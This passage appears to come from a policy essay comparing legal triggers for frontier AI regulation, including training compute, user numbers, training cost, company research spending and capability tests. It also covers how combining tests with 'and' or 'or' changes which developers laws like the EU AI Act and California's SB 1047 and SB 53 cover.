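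Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Industries with far more experience disagree. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the limit on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### Counting users or dollars

The number of users is a good guide to how many people a failure could affect. Under the EU's AI Act, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union is presumed to have a high impact on the market, one of the criteria the Commission can use to designate a model below the compute threshold. A company that runs its own service can easily count its accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use copies of it.

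User numbers can't trigger any precautions before release. They are also a much better guide to the risk of accidents than to the risk of misuse, since one malicious user can be enough to cause harm. A model that a company uses only internally has no outside users, however powerful it is. The type of use matters too. A model that helps 5,000 business users decide who gets a job or a loan may do more harm than one that helps 50,000 write advertisements.

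Training cost is much closer to training compute. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that models trained with the most compute cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a threshold at that level automatically exempts smaller developers. A separate cost test keeps that exemption in place as computing becomes cheaper. California's SB 1047 gained its $100 million cost test for this reason, after critics complained that its compute threshold would eventually cover far more than frontier models.

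At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100 chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, so the cost test would have exempted nobody who met the compute test. If the price halved, the same run would cost $70 million, and a developer would need about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to meet both tests. The effective compute threshold would have risen without any change in the law, even though cheaper compute doesn't make a model safer.

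Spending is also easier to disguise than the amount of computation. A company that trains on its own chips can choose the internal price, and one that rents from an investor may get a discount. A law could avoid this by valuing all computing at average market rates, but it would still need to specify which work counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide substantial parts of their work if the rules excluded both recomputation and discarded branches of development, as the European Commission's rules partly do.

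### Regulating the company

In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover the large companies at the frontier instead of particular models. They say the United States has five to ten such companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on research and development of broadly trained AI models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. Because plans count, a company would usually know that the law applied to it before it began a large training run.

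They argue that a model is hard to define because developers fine-tune models, combine them and surround them with other software. If a law requires a report for every new model, someone has to decide which of these changes creates one. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability in any of its systems. Between those reports, it would also report major decisions, whether or not the result counts as a new model.

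Some dangers also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company whose most capable model can act on its own but has no secret information about biological weapons, while a weaker model has that information. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the two together could be. Other dangers come from people's actions rather than a model's features. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check.

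Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so the law also regulates the bank. A widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because attackers keep finding new ways to trick it and the company has to keep responding.

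These are good reasons to give companies duties that extend beyond single models, but weaker reasons to use spending as the trigger. A law could impose company-wide duties on any developer that had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could be a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53 later did something similar by requiring a framework from large frontier developers.

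They argue that a spending trigger would need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models, and that legislators without technical training could follow the changes more easily. That is probably right, but spending is also hard to define. Their sample wording depends partly on whether the research aims at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which a company could dispute. Accountants would also have to decide how much of a data centre's cost counts as research if it also serves customers. These questions matter mostly for companies near the threshold, since one that spends $5 billion would exceed it under almost any accounting rule.

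A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that this would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

Revenue is easier to establish than research spending because companies already report it for other purposes. However, it is a weaker indicator of what a company is building. A start-up with little revenue may use investors' money to train a model, and a supermarket chain may have enormous revenue without developing AI.

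### Small dangerous firms and large harmless ones

The main objection to regulating only large companies is that a small one could build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as proof that small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky models. As methods improve, more companies will be able to build such models for less than $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies may be inadequate if smaller firms can also build dangerous systems. They think the law could cover those firms with a second, lower trigger if there were only a manageable number of them, but don't expect the number to stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may have or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between governments. Ball and Ramakrishnan support heavy spending on protecting critical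 infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

Their defence is that the leading companies will still create new risks, which regulators will need to understand first. This is a good argument for an entity-based rule, but it doesn't show that such a rule could replace every other trigger. A compute threshold has the same weakness with small models, so replacing it with an entity-based rule wouldn't fix that weakness.

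A large company may also build nothing dangerous. It might spend $1 billion on trying to make small models cheaper or on a large model that performs poorly, and it would still have the same duties as a company with a much more dangerous system. A regular report would be a small expense for a company with that budget, but annual audits or a licence would be harder to justify.

The table compares all these triggers with training compute.

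| Trigger | When is it known? | Is it cheap to establish? | Can the developer manipulate it? | How closely does it track harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | Yes | Somewhat, through counting rules | Loosely |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | No, if done thoroughly | Yes, through weak testing | More closely |
| Risk estimates | Reliably, not even at release | No | Yes, through optimistic assumptions | Most closely, if accurate |
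| Number of users | After release | Yes for online services, no for open weights | Somewhat | Well for accidents, poorly for misuse |
| Training cost | Roughly, before training | Yes | Somewhat, through pricing and accounting | Loosely, and less as prices fall |
| Revenue | Before training | Yes | Little, if affiliates count | Poorly |
| AI research spending | Before training, if plans count | Fairly | Somewhat, through accounting | Loosely, but includes dangers outside any one model |

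### Using different triggers at different stages

Since no trigger does well on every criterion, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose using three for different purposes. Compute is the first filter, as in Heim and Koessler's paper. A model above the compute threshold gets closer scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security. Capability tests then determine whether it needs more safeguards or the developer should pause. Risk estimates mainly help to decide in advance which capabilities should require those safeguards or a pause.

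Suppose officials decide how much a single model may add to the yearly risk of a biological attack. Experts map how a model could contribute to an attack, and conclude that the risk would exceed the limit if a model could guide a novice through acquiring a pathogen. That ability becomes the capability threshold. Later, a company plans a training run above the compute threshold, notifies the regulator and secures the model. If tests show that the model has the ability, the company must add safeguards that bring the risk within the limit before it releases the model.

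The design uses each measure where its weaknesses matter least. Compute predicts harm poorly, but it is used only to select models for closer examination. Risk estimates are unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues want them to inform decisions but not determine them. They also think companies setting capability thresholds have focused too much on whether a model could cause great harm and too little on how likely that is, which can make the thresholds too strict.

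Like any first filter, the compute threshold in this design still misses dangerous models below it. A model above it may also go without the safeguards if testers fail to draw out what it can do, which could easily have happened with Astra in the standard harness.

Bommasani and colleagues agree that compute should at most be a first filter, but they don't propose a fixed sequence. They advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of each rule. An exemption based on revenue or staff numbers may be appropriate for protecting start-ups. Test results are a better basis for rules meant to prevent misuse, and the number of users is a better basis for rules meant to limit disruption from widespread use. They find test results and observed impact promising, but ask which tests are trustworthy enough for a law. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure itself, not only adjust the threshold.

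This advice is more flexible than the layered design and suits a law with several unrelated aims, but a company might have to check a different trigger for every duty. The layered design is better for a law concerned mainly with catastrophic misuse, because each stage leads to the next.

### Joining two tests

When a law combines two tests, its coverage depends heavily on whether a developer must meet both or only one. The British government left this open in 2024 when it suggested combining compute with capability tests. The table shows four invented developers and tests whether each has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

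| Developer | Training compute of largest model | AI research spending | Compute "and" spending | Compute "or" spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | 3 × 10²⁶ | $8 billion | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Large company with efficient models | 5 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Biology laboratory | 10²³ | $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |

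Each test alone would cover two of the four developers. A rule requiring both tests would cover one, and a rule requiring either would cover three. In general, requiring both can't cover more developers than the narrower test does alone, while requiring either covers at least as many as the broader test. Adding a second requirement to a compute threshold can therefore exempt some models above the threshold, but it can't catch dangerous models below it.

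The heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. SB 1047 combined compute and cost in the same way. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper on Britain's planned AI bill, recommended a similar but looser rule. The bill would at first apply only to well-resourced developers of highly capable systems, because they could best bear the burden and the government had limited resources for enforcement. The paper also recommended that expert authorities, not Parliament, set most of the technical details, including thresholds.

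The EU is closer to an "or" rule, since a model can count as posing systemic risk through either its compute or designation by the Commission. But designation isn't automatic, so a capable model below 10²⁵ operations doesn't count until officials notice it and act. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used ones. Lawmakers would have to join these tests with "or" to add models that compute alone would miss.

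The choice can vary with the duty. For a short report to a regulator, joining the tests with "or" makes sense because the report places little burden on a harmless company. For an annual audit, "and" would exempt companies that meet only one test, such as the start-up in the table. Neither version would cover the biology laboratory, which would need a separate rule, such as one based on hazardous data.
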